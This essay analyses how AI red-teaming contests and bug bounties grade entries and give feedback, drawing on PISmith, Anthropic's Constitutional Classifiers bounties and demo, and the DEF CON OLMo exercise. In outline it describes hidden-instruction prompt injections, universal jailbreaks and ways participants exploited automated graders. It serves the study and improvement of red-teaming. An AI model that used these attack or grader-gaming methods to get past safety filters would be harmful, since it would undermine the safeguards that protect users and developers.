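AI judges can do much better when success is a definite event. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in text that an AI model would read, such as instructions to promote a product or pass on a phishing message. Two people and an AI judge separately decided whether the model had carried out the hidden instruction, and the judge agreed with them in 196 of 200 cases. In the other four, it had accepted a partial or ambiguous success. An organiser can probably trust a quick AI verdict on whether an agent sent an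 email more than one on whether an answer was dangerously detailed.

### What contributors do once they know the judge

Anyone who can try again as often as she likes will eventually get a false success. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, the chance of at least one false acceptance in n failed attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

After 100 attempts it is 63%. This holds even if she isn't trying to cheat and stops when the judge accepts an attempt, as the contest intends.

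Schwinn and colleagues saw the same problem with an automated attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it looked like the most successful attack they tested, but it was the least successful after they corrected for false acceptances. They recommend collecting several accepted responses for each target instead of stopping at the first, and a contest could also require this.

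Letting entrants appeal to a person corrects only some of an AI judge's errors, because nobody appeals against an acceptance they didn't deserve. In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, experts from the British and American AI institutes heard appeals against the AI judges' decisions, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The organisers later ran the accepted attacks through a stricter AI judge before choosing examples for a permanent test of AI agents. They could also have had people check a random sample of acceptances during the contest and told entrants what kinds of mistake they found.

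### What Anthropic told its red teamers

Anthropic has run several red-teaming exercises on its Constitutional Classifiers, and changed what it told participants each time. These filters read a user's messages and the model's replies and block dangerous material, mainly about weapons. The red teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field.

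| Exercise | Feedback during the exercise | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| First bounty, over two months | Which answers had passed, after grading; usually one resubmission | $15,000 |
| Public demo, 3–10 February 2025 | An automatic pass or fail on each of eight levels | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Later bounties | Sample questions and their marking schemes, in advance, in the most recent ones | $25,000 to $35,000 |

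In the first bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions. To mark an answer, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer the same question and turned those answers into a list of key points. An AI grader then counted how many of the points appeared in the participant's answer. If the unguarded model averaged 10 points out of 12, an answer with 5 would pass.

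Participants sent in 113 reports, and none got all ten answers past this halfway mark. They saw only which answers had passed, not their scores or the marking scheme.

But Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants replaced a dangerous question with a harmless one on a related subject, and got a textbook answer that happened to include many of the right terms. Others got very long answers, which covered more points. One answer to a harmless question scored 8 out of 12, close to an unguarded model's 10, although the researchers judged it much less useful to an attacker.

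It isn't clear that the participants were gaming the grader on purpose. They had to reword their questions anyway to get past the filter, and vague wording leads to vague answers. Asking for a long, detailed reply is also natural when the task is to get details. If participants had learned to do this from their feedback, they should have done it more in their resubmissions than in their first attempts, but Sharma and colleagues don't report that comparison.

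The payment rule was a more obvious problem, because an answer counted in full once it had half the detail of an answer from an unguarded model, and participants gained nothing by improving it further. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later bounty, Anthropic multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer that reached 75%.

That bounty also gave people practice material. Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions and handed out the old ones with their marking schemes. Participants could see what a good answer looked like without seeing how Anthropic would mark the new questions. This could save a lot of misdirected work. On an older version of the filters, the four attacks that got every question answered had taken an average of 27 hours each, by the participants' own estimates.

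Cunningham and colleagues say the practice material improved the quality of submissions, but they also changed the rewards and the form of access at the same time and had no comparison group. Access no longer used up credits, which made it easier to take part. Across their exercises, they counted queries only from people whom the filters blocked more than 5% of the time, because others might have come to use the model for something else. A program with free access would need a similar rule to measure retention.

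In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited people to attack an updated system and offered a top reward of $25,000, which was higher than before.

### Instant passes in a public demo

The February 2025 demo gave much faster feedback. Anyone could join, and an automatic grader decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass each level. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, or about 11 hours per person. The number who passed the first level was also 339, so the participant count seems to leave out people who tried but never passed a level.

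Nobody cleared all eight levels of Anthropic's jailbreaking demo in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team, did so in the last two days. Staff then had to decide whether each jailbreak was universal, meaning that the participant had used one strategy throughout, because the grader could not determine this from a single answer. They ruled that one was universal, one was borderline, and two were not universal. Anthropic posted the results three days after the demo closed. It also paid the two entrants who had passed every level without qualifying for an advertised prize, which brought the total to $55,000.

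The grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Most people affected ran it again. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all gradings would have come out differently on a rerun. This figure measures the grader's consistency but not its accuracy, because a grader can make the same mistake every time.

The first bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, while the demo produced one in a similar amount of time. Anthropic acknowledges that the demo's instant grader gave entrants faster feedback than a real attacker would get, since an attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. The quick feedback may well have helped, but we can't credit the result to it because the demo also used a less restrictive version of the filters and different questions.

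### A panel that ruled within a weekend

At DEF CON in August 2024, participants looked for undocumented flaws in OLMo, an AI model from the Allen Institute for AI, and human judges gave them verdicts within two days. Participants had to write a report showing a systematic failure rather than a single bad answer, so the judges had to assess an argument with evidence.

McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 fund. To manage the load, they first checked whether a reported flaw mattered and studied the evidence only if it did. They returned most reports at this first stage, often with a standard reply. Volunteers also acted as advocates for the participants and helped them fix their reports.

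Even so, the judges worked nonstop all weekend, according to CSET (2024). At ten hours a day, 200 reports would mean a ruling every six minutes, not counting resubmissions, and few organisers could keep up that pace for a month.

People learned from the feedback what to do next. The winner of the prize for best single submission, whose account CSET published, had used eight prompts to show that OLMo would invent laws and give legal advice about them. A judge commented that the report had great potential but needed 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more and resubmitted. He says the comment motivated him both financially and personally. He learned from it that the idea was good, how far he was from the reward and how to get there, which he would not have learned from a rejection or a score.

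Another participant began with single prompts that got past the model's filter, and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. He won some of the $50 bounties and, after several conversations with the judges, two of the $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. His winnings totaled $2,350, which implies seven $50 bounties.

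McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the small payments. They watched him closely, but this is their opinion about one man, who was also getting personal advice and had been told that larger rewards were available. Participants could also mass-produce the kind of single prompt that earned these payments, and so many arrived that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. This frustrated the same participant again, because the kind of work the judges had just rewarded no longer counted. An organiser who wants to pay for early progress could avoid this by announcing a limit per person at the start.

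While reading reports, the judges also discovered that the organisers had connected the model to its filter more permissively than intended, which an automatic grader would have missed. But they had trouble assessing answers in Japanese and Korean, and from the second day they accepted only English. Quick human feedback depends on judges who know the subject and the language.

McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing accepted reports during the event, and perhaps rejected ones, so that participants can see what the judges want. This would save the judges from explaining the same thing repeatedly, but it might also lead people to submit copies of reports that had just been accepted.

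### Status updates and reports of what changed

A status update, such as curl's public assessment label, shows a contributor where her work is in the process but not whether it is good. Organisers can send these updates with little effort, and one bug hunter told Akgul and colleagues that getting updates made delays acceptable.

This has some experimental support. In *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011), people who waited for results on a simulated travel website valued the service more when it showed them which airlines it was searching. Those waits were much shorter, at a minute or less, and the site always delivered results. A bug hunter whose report is still marked "under review" in its sixth week may conclude that nobody is reviewing it.

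An impact report comes later and describes what the work changed. The DEF CON organisers could give one almost immediately, because they were testing the documentation and could edit it on the spot. After the reports about legal advice, they added a warning that the model was not a substitute for a qualified professional, so the winner could see what his work had changed. For attacks that will go into training data, the developer usually can't be so specific, but it could report how many attacks of each kind it used and whether the next model resisted them better.

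The closest evidence on whether showing people the effect of their work brings them back is Buell, Porter and Norton's (2021) study of an app that Boston residents use to report problems such as potholes and graffiti. People who received photographs of the city dealing with their requests submitted more requests, of more kinds, over the following year. Most studies of feedback don't measure continued contribution as this one did. But residents benefit from the repairs they request, and a photograph of a filled pothole shows one person's effect far more clearly than a table of training results could. None of the red-teaming exercises described here compared people who got an impact report with people who didn't.
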